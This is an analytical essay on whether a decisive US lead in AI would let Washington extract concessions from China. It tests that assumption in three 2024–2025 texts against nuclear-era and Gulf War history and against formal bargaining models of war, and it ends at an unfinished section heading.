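# Does an AI lead give bargaining power? The assumption in 2024–2025 writings on a decisive US lead

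## The three texts and the assumption they share

In 2024 and 2025, several American writers on AI proposed that the United States, alone or with its allies, get far ahead of China in the technology and use that lead to settle the terms on which both countries would live with it. Others warned that China would sabotage such an attempt before it succeeded. Three texts stand out in this debate: *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They differ on what China would do, but all three assume, mostly without argument, that a state far enough ahead in AI could obtain a great deal from the states behind it.

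An AI lead is how far one state's usable AI is ahead of another's. Writers usually express it in months or years. For example, if the best Chinese systems can do today what the best American systems could do nine months ago, the United States has a nine-month lead. The leader is the state ahead, which in these texts is the United States, and the rival is the state behind, usually China. The texts also often refer to two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least as capable as people across all mental tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

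### Who wrote the texts and what they recommend

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024) after leaving OpenAI, where he had belonged to the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than their makers. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios's summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He wrote for readers outside the "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco, who he believed understood what was coming. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence likely by the end of the decade. He wanted the United States to protect its AI laboratories against Chinese espionage, build its computing clusters at home, hold a lead of about two years, and offer China a deal once an American victory was clear.

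Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* for a general audience. The essay is mostly about medicine, poverty and work, and international politics takes up part of one of its five sections. There he offered, as his "current guess", an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage in AI and uses it both as a threat and as an inducement. He acknowledged the limits of his knowledge and said that experts in several fields, including international relations, should write a better version of the essay.

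Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly for people who make national security policy, and summarized its argument for general readers in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that a nation about to obtain superintelligence would be an emergency for its rivals, which might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". They advise governments to build a system of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on that threat. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

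### Four links

The shared assumption is that the further ahead a state is, the more it can obtain from its rival. It contains four separate claims, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. An AI lead becomes military or economic superiority.
2. That superiority changes what would happen if the two sides made no deal.
3. The rival sees this.
4. The rival therefore concedes more than it would have conceded to an equal.

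Aschenbrenner sets out all four. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he compares the military value of a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He adds that such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. He expects the Chinese government to recognize this ("They'll know they won't win") and negotiate. Most of the chapter's argument about power is about how a lead produces military superiority, with examples and numbers, while China's understanding and concession share a single paragraph near the end.

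Amodei covers the same ground in a few sentences. His coalition achieves "robust military superiority", wins over more and more of the world, and leaves its remaining adversaries "better off taking the same bargain" as everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also believe that superintelligence would bring enormous power and that rivals would see it coming, which is why they expect sabotage. They reverse the roles for American readers, asking how the United States might reasonably respond if Beijing had the lead and was close to superintelligence, and few of those readers will expect Washington to ask Beijing for terms.

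Even if a text is right that an AI lead produces military superiority, it can be wrong that the rival will therefore concede. Suppose the United States fields weapons that China cannot match, and Chinese leaders know it. The United States might still get no better settlement. Chinese leaders might refuse to sign anything because they see nothing that would hold the United States to its promises afterward, or they might have attacked American data centers a year earlier, when they still could.

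The earlier steps are also open to doubt. Amodei himself gives a reason for caution about how quickly AI becomes power. He writes that several things would slow even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": experiments and hardware that run at their own pace, missing data, laws, and people's habits. He is thinking mainly of medicine, but a factory for missile interceptors faces much the same obstacles. If turning better software into working weapons takes three years, a one-year lead may be gone before it has any military effect. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* treats a lasting, decisive lead for either country as unlikely and notes that many policy discussions assume a winner-takes-all contest without saying so.

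Not every kind of superiority changes what would happen without a deal. Better drones and hacking tools would matter a great deal in a limited war, but much less in a crisis where each side can still destroy the other's cities. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore needs his further claim about disarming a nuclear power. If the United States could not disarm China, the worst outcome for each country would be roughly as bad as it was before the US lead.

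The writers do not always make clear how much superiority they mean. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, quotes that definition and treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage as versions of one thesis, but they may be different claims. A state that could dominate the world without heavy losses has little need to bargain and could dictate the settlement. In Amodei's scenario, adversaries accept the bargain partly to "not fight a superior foe", which implies that they could still resist. The settlement depends more on what the rival can still do when the superiority is less complete.

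### Leverage, victory and deterrence

Leverage is how much better a settlement a state can get because of what it could do if talks failed. For example, an employee with a second job offer can ask for a higher salary because the offer changes what would happen to her and her employer if they didn't agree, even though her work is no better than before. The offer helps her only if her employer believes it exists and that she would take it. Even then, if she asks for more than she is worth to the firm, the firm will let her go.

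Military superiority gives leverage only if the stronger side would plausibly use it and using it would leave the weaker side worse off than the deal on offer. In 1975 Iceland, which has no army or navy, extended its exclusive fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, and Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers there. Britain would clearly have won a real war, but it was never going to fight one over cod, and Iceland could threaten to close an important NATO base on its soil. In 1976 Britain accepted tight limits on its fishing in the zone.

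Deterring an attack is also different from winning concessions. A state deters an attack by persuading others to leave things as they are, but to win concessions it has to persuade them to change what they are doing, often in public and with some loss to themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence and thought it generally harder than deterrence. North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 made invading the country more dangerous, but the United Nations Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions on it over the same years.

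The texts from 2024 tend not to distinguish defense and deterrence from winning concessions. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough "to avoid being undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies", which is a matter of defense and deterrence. He also wants their adversaries to "give up competing with democracies", which would be a very large concession. An AI lead might well be enough for the first aim but far from enough for the second.

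Aschenbrenner's chapter also describes a use for a lead that requires no leverage, because China need not agree to anything. A country two years ahead can pause for six months during a dangerous period to check that its systems are under control and still be ahead, whereas a country two months ahead would lose its lead. Aschenbrenner writes of the chance to "cash in" parts of the lead in this way, but he does not discuss the fact that months used for caution are no longer available for impressing the rival. A government that wants both safety and a favorable settlement may have to choose how much of its lead to use for each.

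### What the official documents assert

The belief that leading in AI matters also reached official Washington, though in a less developed form. Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They ask for long-term government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Secretary of Defense to give items needed for AI the highest priority rating for defense orders. Their stated aim is "U.S. AGI leadership".

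The recommendation contains nothing about what the United States would do with that leadership, or what China would do differently because of it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified it when the report came out by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His argument supports only the step from a technological lead to superiority. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the commissioners were calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

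Elsewhere in the same summary, the commissioners do discuss leverage, predicting that the Chinese Communist Party will try to "sanctions proof" its finances and reduce Western leverage in the event of a conflict. This prediction is a difficulty for anyone who expects a rival to wait for the leader's terms, because a rival that sees pressure coming can spend the years beforehand making itself less vulnerable to it.

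*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, follows a similar pattern. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and its introduction claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". The plan compares winning this race to winning the space race. That comparison is less helpful than it looks, because American astronauts reached the Moon first in 1969 and the Soviet Union gave up nothing in return.

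*America's AI Action Plan* does use the verb "leverage" in its section on diplomacy, but in reference to countries other than China. The United States should "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance" by exporting American chips, models and standards to friendly countries, and should prevent adversaries from "free-riding" on its work. The section calls for countering Chinese influence and restricting Chinese access to chips, but mentions no bargain with China. The administration's later National Security Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, asserts just as flatly that AI "will decide the future of military power".

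These documents therefore support the bargaining assumption less than their language of racing and winning suggests. They assert that an AI lead brings superiority, but they do not discuss whether a rival would concede anything as a result. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, an attack on Amodei's proposal, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that the fuller strategy was gaining support in American and allied national security circles, where some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

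### Other strategies on offer

Racing for a lead and then bargaining from it was never the only plan available. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, surveyed existing AI strategy documents for RAND, an American policy research institute. They credit the Action Plan with a wide range of short- and medium-term steps but find that a comprehensive national strategy has received little attention. They then sketch six archetypes, each a simplified strategy with a different main objective. A machine-written summary, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era* in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists them as follows:

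| Archetype | Main objective |
|---|---|
| Technology leadership | Stay ahead in frontier models, computing power and chips |
| Domestic diffusion | Get AI into use across the economy faster than others |
| Global network predominance | Make other countries rely on American chips, cloud services and models |
| Safety and alignment | Prevent catastrophes and keep AI trustworthy |
| Benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and education |
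| Benefits for the world | Use AI against global problems and earn goodwill |

No archetype in this list has a settlement with China as its main objective. Amodei's entente combines parts of several, with technology leadership as the threat and shared benefits as the inducement. Global network predominance comes closest to producing leverage in the strict sense without a war, because a country that depends on American data centers would lose something if Washington cut it off. It would work best on countries that accept this dependence, which China has good reason to avoid.

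The diffusion strategy defines a lead differently, because it holds that countries gain more power from using a new technology widely than from inventing it first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes this case at length, describing the contest as a marathon of adoption that American security officials have mistaken for a sprint to AGI. If that is right, a few months' advantage in the best laboratory model may be a poor guide to national power. Mazarr and Agachi likewise caution that AI may take longer to change the ranking of states than some enthusiasts claim. The diffusion strategy also shows that a government can have good reasons to want an AI lead, such as productivity and growth, even if the lead never wins a concession from Beijing.

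Other proposals deal with the rival more directly and expect less from being ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that enjoying the benefits of AI at all requires a security architecture that keeps competing powers reasonably stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what either government might do if it thought the other was close to superintelligence. Instead of threats of preventive war, Mazarr proposes assurances, resilience and mutual restraint, with the United States seeking Chinese restraint by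 offering its own.

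## The historical cases the texts rely on, 1946 to 1991

Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Hendrycks and his co-authors all appeal to history where their arguments are thin. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War and the spread of nuclear controls, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", and *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions two preventive attacks that never took place. In nearly all of these cases a much stronger state faced a weaker one, so they can help show whether the weaker state gave something up because of the gap in power or the stronger one only gained the ability to win a war.

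### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a clearer lead than any country is likely to have in AI. It tried to use this lead to negotiate a settlement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (speech reprinted in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the plan, a new international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could threaten world security, take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and inspect and license everything else. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Violators would face swift punishment, and the five great powers could not use their Security Council vetoes to escape it. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it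 had and hand over its knowledge.

The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Baruch defended this order by saying that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. Stalin could have made the same argument for keeping control of his uranium. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks first, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946).

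In December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's papers, gives two reasons for the refusal. Stalin had started a crash program to build his own bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. The second reason counts against the expectation that a lead brings concessions, because the American lead itself gave Stalin a motive to resist American terms. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his.

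Stalin also lost little by refusing. Baruch himself thought another country might need only several years to build a bomb, and Truman attached no threat to the offer. If the talks failed, the Soviet Union would be vulnerable for a while and then have its own bomb. The United States kept its bombs and built more. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were shrinking quickly. As the United States relied more on the bomb for defense, it became less willing to trade it away.

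Some evidence suggests that the US nuclear monopoly did give bargaining power. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946 after American and United Nations pressure, and Stalin never attacked Western Europe. In November 1946 he also approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, which earlier Soviet proposals had lacked. But he put the inspectors under the Security Council, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center documents show that his foreign minister had suggested adding inspection because the Americans were scoring points on the issue. Western Europe is at most a case of deterrence. In June 1948, while the monopoly still held, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. He lifted the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

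The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, is better evidence that superiority gives bargaining power. In late 1961, American intelligence found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, when the United States had over 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994). A year later, Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles he had secretly placed in Cuba. This was a real concession to a country with far more nuclear weapons, and it was made without a war. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the United States had overwhelming conventional forces nearby. Historians still disagree about how much the nuclear balance mattered, and statistical studies of many crises have not settled the question.

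### Preventive attacks that did not happen

A leading state that cannot get a rival to stop building a weapon may consider destroying the rival's program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who "seriously pondered" crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

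Russell's position was closer to the bargaining assumption than this summary suggests. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued mainly that the United States should use its monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war and being ready to fight if the threat failed. He thought Stalin would probably give way. Truman never tried this. The American stockpile was small at first, and bombing Soviet cities would not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the first Soviet test later than it came, and the idea of an unprovoked attack repelled many American leaders. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the general in charge of the Air War College after he spoke publicly about bombing Soviet nuclear sites.

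American officials came closer to attacking China. In 1963 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, and Kennedy's government wanted China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. According to declassified records published in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban. In April they sent back options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants, but warned that there was "no guarantee" that force or anything else would win Chinese cooperation. That June, at a White House meeting on the test ban, someone raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the phrase in his journal, which the National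 Security Archive reproduced in *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main arguments against an attack. He thought the United States might not have found all the targets, and that China would rebuild within four or five years, probably underground. He also thought China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He expected a nuclear China to be cautious anyway, because the United States could strike it and it could not strike back. He was right to worry about the targets. Burr and Richelson show that American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and were surprised that it used uranium.

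Kennedy's advisers had hoped to act jointly with Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, would not discuss joint action in 1963, and in September 1964 he told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. By then Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning for president on a peace platform, had accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

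The United States got neither a Chinese signature on the test ban nor a halt to the program, although it was far ahead in nuclear weapons. This is a poor precedent for Aschenbrenner's argument. It gives Hendrycks and his co-authors more support, since serious people clearly did consider attacking, but in both of their examples the stronger state was considering an attack on a weaker one to protect its lead. Their theory mainly requires a state that is falling behind to attack the one ahead. American officials could tolerate a few Chinese bombs because the United States would still be far stronger. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might be much less patient, and in that respect the precedents may understate the danger.

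### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Aschenbrenner relies most on the nuclear order of the 1950s and 1960s. In his account, the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime, backed by American military power. He wants the United States to do the same with superintelligence and calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

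The first half of that bargain dates from December 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations. He proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. By then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for four years and had just tested a thermonuclear device. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a founding member. In separate agreements, the United States gave research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised not to use them for weapons. India nevertheless made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

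The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. States that had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament and not to help others get the weapons. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the treaty together and submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967.

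Moscow had its own reasons to want the treaty, above all its fear of a West German bomb. Burr and Richelson note that in January 1963 the American diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear-armed Germany. He thought this shared interest might help them work together against the Chinese program. The treaty left the Soviet arsenal intact and required real sacrifices mainly from third countries.

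The treaty has done a lot of good. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later there are nine. American power is much of the reason. West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs, relied on American protection instead, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop secret programs in Taiwan and South Korea. These governments needed the United States for their defense, which gave Washington a lot of leverage over them. Leading and sharing can work with allies and dependents, particularly when the main rival wants the same thing.

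However, Aschenbrenner's plan is aimed at China, which would have to accept limits. The equivalent in 1968 would have been for the Soviet Union to give up its bombs and let in inspectors in return for reactors, which was never a possibility. China itself stayed out of the treaty until 1992, when it joined as a recognized nuclear power. Aschenbrenner's own footnote on arms control also weakens the comparison, because its example is of two rivals agreeing when they were roughly equal. He argues that the American–Soviet cuts of the 1980s aimed at a stable balance because each side would still have thousands of warheads and a cheater could not have gained a decisive advantage.

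### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main example of decisive military superiority is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and cites 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

These figures are broadly right but less exact than they look. The figure of about 290 deaths covers only Americans, roughly half of whom died from accidents and other causes outside combat. Britain lost 47 more, and other coalition members also had losses. There is no reliable count of the Iraqi dead, and published estimates range from fewer than 10,000 to about 100,000. Postwar counts of Iraqi tank losses were lower than the first claims and include tanks that their crews abandoned. These corrections don't change the military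 result, but technology only partly explains it. Lissner (2016) points out in *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* that the Iraqi army was far weaker than American planners had expected. The coalition's troops were also much better trained.

The coalition had ample time to use its superiority to win a concession. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In November the Security Council authorized force unless Iraq left by 15 January 1991. Saddam Hussein gave up one asset in December by freeing his Western hostages, but he kept Kuwait. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva for more than six hours. Aziz refused even to accept the letter Baker had brought from President Bush. The bombing began on 17 January.

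The offers came after that, mostly through Moscow. Iraq's terms changed quickly in February, as the daily chronology of the Institute for Palestine Studies (1991) and reports in the Los Angeles Times (1991) and Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Iraqi Agreement to Pull Out Troops Could Leave Israel Facing a Threat* show:

| Date in 1991 | Iraq's terms for leaving Kuwait | American answer |
|---|---|---|
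| 15 February | Coalition forces leave, Israel leaves the occupied territories, Iraq receives reparations and Kuwait's ruling family loses power | Bush calls the offer "a cruel hoax" |
| 21–22 February | Withdrawal starts on the second day after a ceasefire; sanctions end once two-thirds of the troops are out; the other UN resolutions lapse at the end | An ultimatum to start leaving by noon on 23 February and finish within a week |
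| 23 February | Withdrawal within three weeks of a ceasefire, after which the UN resolutions lapse | Ground attack on 24 February |

Within about a week, Iraq had dropped its demands about Israel, reparations and Kuwait's rulers. These concessions are the best evidence in the Gulf War for the idea that superiority brings concessions. On the morning of 23 February, Gorbachev told the British prime minister, John Major, that the Iraqi leadership had accepted the Soviet proposals, according to a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive (1991). But Saddam made the concessions after five weeks of bombing, when the coalition was already using its superiority, and they did not get him a deal.

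By then the two sides were about two weeks apart on the timetable for Iraq's withdrawal. The gap mattered because the Iraqi army could take most of its tanks home in three weeks but would have to abandon many of them if it had only one. The Bush administration did not want that army to survive and threaten Kuwait again. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev (1991) wrote in his diary that Bush wanted to strike Saddam dead, not appease him. Iraq offered more as its position worsened, but Washington had less and less reason to accept anything short of its full demands.

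One explanation for why Saddam had not yielded in January, when withdrawal would have spared him the bombing, is that he did not know how badly he would lose. The Washington Institute reported that Soviet officials thought his advisers were afraid to bring him bad news. His records, which American forces captured in 2003, show that he and his aides were still misreading events as the ground attack began, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2011). The American side also misjudged the coalition's advantage. Lissner quotes an American general who said before the war that it was "not inconceivable we could lose". If the coalition's own generals could not see how large its advantage was, Saddam could hardly be expected to concede because of it.

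Another explanation is that leaving Kuwait under threat looked more dangerous to Saddam than fighting. He had enemies at home and reason to suspect that the United States would keep up the pressure after he withdrew. His view of the result fits this explanation. *The Victor* (Jamieson, 2015), an Air Force history, describes how he concluded that he had won, because he was still in power and had kept enough of his elite troops to crush the Shiite and Kurdish uprisings that followed. Almost half of the Republican Guard's major equipment had escaped destruction. A leader who cares most about staying in power may accept losing a large part of his army more readily than surrendering publicly.

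Mistaken expectations explain what happened in January 1991 better than what happened in late February. By then Saddam had seen what coalition aircraft could do, but he still asked for terms that would let his army go home intact. His fear for his position and Washington's unwillingness to settle for a partial success better explain the final weeks.

Iraq did accept many demands after its defeat. At the ceasefire talks in Safwan on 3 March, its generals quickly agreed to release prisoners and accept a line separating the armies. In April Iraq also accepted a Security Council resolution that required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. But the United States made a concession too. As Jamieson recounts, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, allowed Iraqi helicopters to fly, including armed ones, and Saddam used them against the uprisings. Disputes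 over inspections went on for years, and the United States and its allies patrolled no-fly zones over Iraq until they invaded in 2003.

The war therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large technological lead can make a battle very one-sided, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival facing such a lead will negotiate before fighting.

### "Eternal 1991"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the phrase "eternal 1991" for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes this part of the essay as a hope for the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. The year 1991 was a high point of American power. The Gulf War ended in February, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

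The end of the Cold War is the texts' best precedent for large concessions without a war. Between 1987 and 1991 Gorbachev agreed to destroy more medium-range missiles than the United States did, cut his army by half a million men, let the governments of Eastern Europe fall and accepted a united Germany in NATO. Soviet officers had warned for years that their country was falling behind in electronics, and the economy could not bear the cost of competing. A long Western lead in technology and wealth made Gorbachev's choices more attractive. The West also offered him rewards, including West German money and credits during the negotiations over German unity. This mixture of pressure and reward looks a lot like the one Amodei recommends.

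The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no Western government could have disarmed it. Gorbachev chose to reform, whereas Leonid Brezhnev had faced many of the same economic problems and had not. The leaders of Russia and other Soviet republics brought about the breakup of the Soviet Union, with nationalism, a failed coup and economic crisis all playing a part. It was not a concession to the United States. Bush had not asked for it, and in August 1991 he went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". The breakup that December went well beyond anything Washington had demanded, so it is little evidence of what a stronger state can obtain through demands.

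China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse for decades as a warning. In a speech to party officials in late 2012, Xi Jinping blamed it partly on a loss of ideological conviction and on the failure of anyone to resist. A Chinese government that takes this lesson from 1991 would be more likely to tighten its control when it fell behind than to copy Gorbachev.

The American advantage of 1991 did not last either. Lissner writes that the Gulf War showed Moscow and Beijing the gap in military technology, and that both spent heavily to catch up and to find ways around American strengths. By 2016 the United States still had the world's strongest armed forces, but its conventional superiority was no longer overwhelming, and weapons that had been rare in 1991 were common.

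## What bargaining theory says about power and concessions

Stalin in 1946 and Saddam Hussein in January 1991 both turned down terms from a much stronger opponent. The bargaining model of war helps explain why a government might reasonably do this, and how much a stronger state can expect to get. The model starts from the puzzle that states fight even though war destroys lives and property, leaving them less to divide. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a similar division in advance and both be better off.

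In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. He gave the example of two people dividing $100, who can fight over it at a cost of $20 each. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight leaves each with $30 on average. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

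### The range of possible deals

Between states, the prize is whatever they dispute, such as territory, influence over other countries or the rules for AI. Set its total value at 1. In a war, the leader wins everything with probability p and otherwise loses everything. Fighting costs the leader c_L and the rival c_R, both as fractions of the prize. An AI lead enters the model mainly by raising p, though it might also lower c_L. On average, war is then worth:

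- p − c_L to the leader
- 1 − p − c_R to the rival

The leader prefers any share above p − c_L to fighting. The rival prefers any share above 1 − p − c_R to fighting, which means the leader's share must be below p + c_R. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the leader's share lies between p − c_L and p + c_R. This bargaining range has width c_L + c_R, so it exists whenever war is costly.

The width of the bargaining range does not depend on p, so the whole range moves in the leader's favor as the leader grows stronger. Once one end reaches 0 or 1, any part of the range beyond that limit no longer corresponds to a possible division. Military superiority therefore changes which deals are possible, but in this simple model it does not make a deal easier to reach.

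The costs c_L and c_R are fractions of the prize, so they depend on how much each side values it. If there is little to win, both are large even if the war would do little damage. In the cod dispute with Iceland, for example, Britain's p was close to 1, but its c_L was also very high.

### When extra power brings nothing

If talks fail, things usually stay as they are. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, built this into a model in which two states take turns making offers and can attack instead of answering. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the existing division, and satisfied otherwise. If both states are satisfied, neither can credibly threaten war to change the division, so it stays the same. Powell developed this approach in his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, which has chapters on bargaining in the shadow of power and on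 what happens when power shifts.

Suppose that the leader and the rival each hold half of the prize, and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize by going to war, whoever wins. If p is the leader's chance of winning, the leader expects p − 0.2 from war, so it would rather fight than keep its half only if p is above 0.7. The rival would rather fight only if p is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the division stays at one half each. A leader that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.69 therefore gains nothing, because the rival can see that the leader would still do worse by fighting than by keeping its half.

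Above 0.7 the leader's threat becomes believable, and what the leader gets depends on who can make a final offer. If the rival can, it offers p − c_L, which is just enough to prevent a war. If the leader can, it demands the most the rival would give up to avoid a war, which is the smaller of p + c_R and the whole prize.

| Leader's win probability (p) | Leader's share if the rival makes the final offer | Leader's share if the leader makes it |
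|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

When the leader's probability of winning, p, is 0.75, the same military advantage is worth either 0.05 or 0.45 to the leader, depending on who makes the final offer. If the leader makes it, the leader gets the whole prize once p reaches 0.8, and more power adds nothing. If the rival makes it, the leader's share keeps growing with p but reaches only 0.8, even when the leader is certain to win.

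Slantchev (2014) explains in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that a state that is sure to lose can still inflict heavy losses on the winner, which gives the winner a reason to grant it some concessions. He credits an early version of this idea to *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 RAND study by Paul Kecskemeti.

Powell's 1996 model gives a reason to expect the lower figures. Suppose the leader demands 0.95 and threatens war if the rival refuses. The rival can offer slightly more than 0.55 instead, and the leader will do better to accept than to fight. The leader gets 0.95 only if it can make itself unable to accept less. In Powell's model, where a state can always make another offer, the satisfied state concedes just what war would be worth to the dissatisfied one.

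The range in which extra power gains the leader nothing also depends on the leader needing something from the rival. In part of his 1995 article, Fearon lets one state take a larger share and leaves the other to accept this or go to war. The leader can then take p + c_R at any level of power. In the example, that is 0.7 even when the odds are equal. A state can take some things this way, such as by occupying an empty island or winning over the rival's trading partners. It can't take an inspection system or a halt to Chinese AI training, because Chinese officials would have to carry these out. Since the goal in the 2024 texts is for China to accept limits or give up competing, the version of the model with a status quo fits them better.

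Making war less damaging to the leader shortens this stretch. If c_L falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's threat becomes believable at p = 0.55 instead of 0.7. At p = 0.75, the least it can get rises from 0.55 to 0.7. An AI system that protected American cities and soldiers could therefore add as much to American leverage as one that made victory more likely. Making war worse for the rival does less. A higher c_R raises the most that the leader could demand, but it does not make a threat believable if fighting would still leave the leader worse off. If c_L is 0.5 or more, as it could easily be in a nuclear war, no win probability gives the leader a believable threat in this example.

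The assumption behind the 2024 texts is an old one in the study of war. A. F. K. Organski, whom Powell quotes, argued that great inequality favors peace because "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants". Powell objects that this treats the stronger side's demands as fixed. A weaker rival is more likely to accept any particular demand, but a stronger leader will also demand more. In his model, these two effects cancel out when both sides know all the relevant facts, and the states reach a deal whatever the balance of power.

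### When power is shifting

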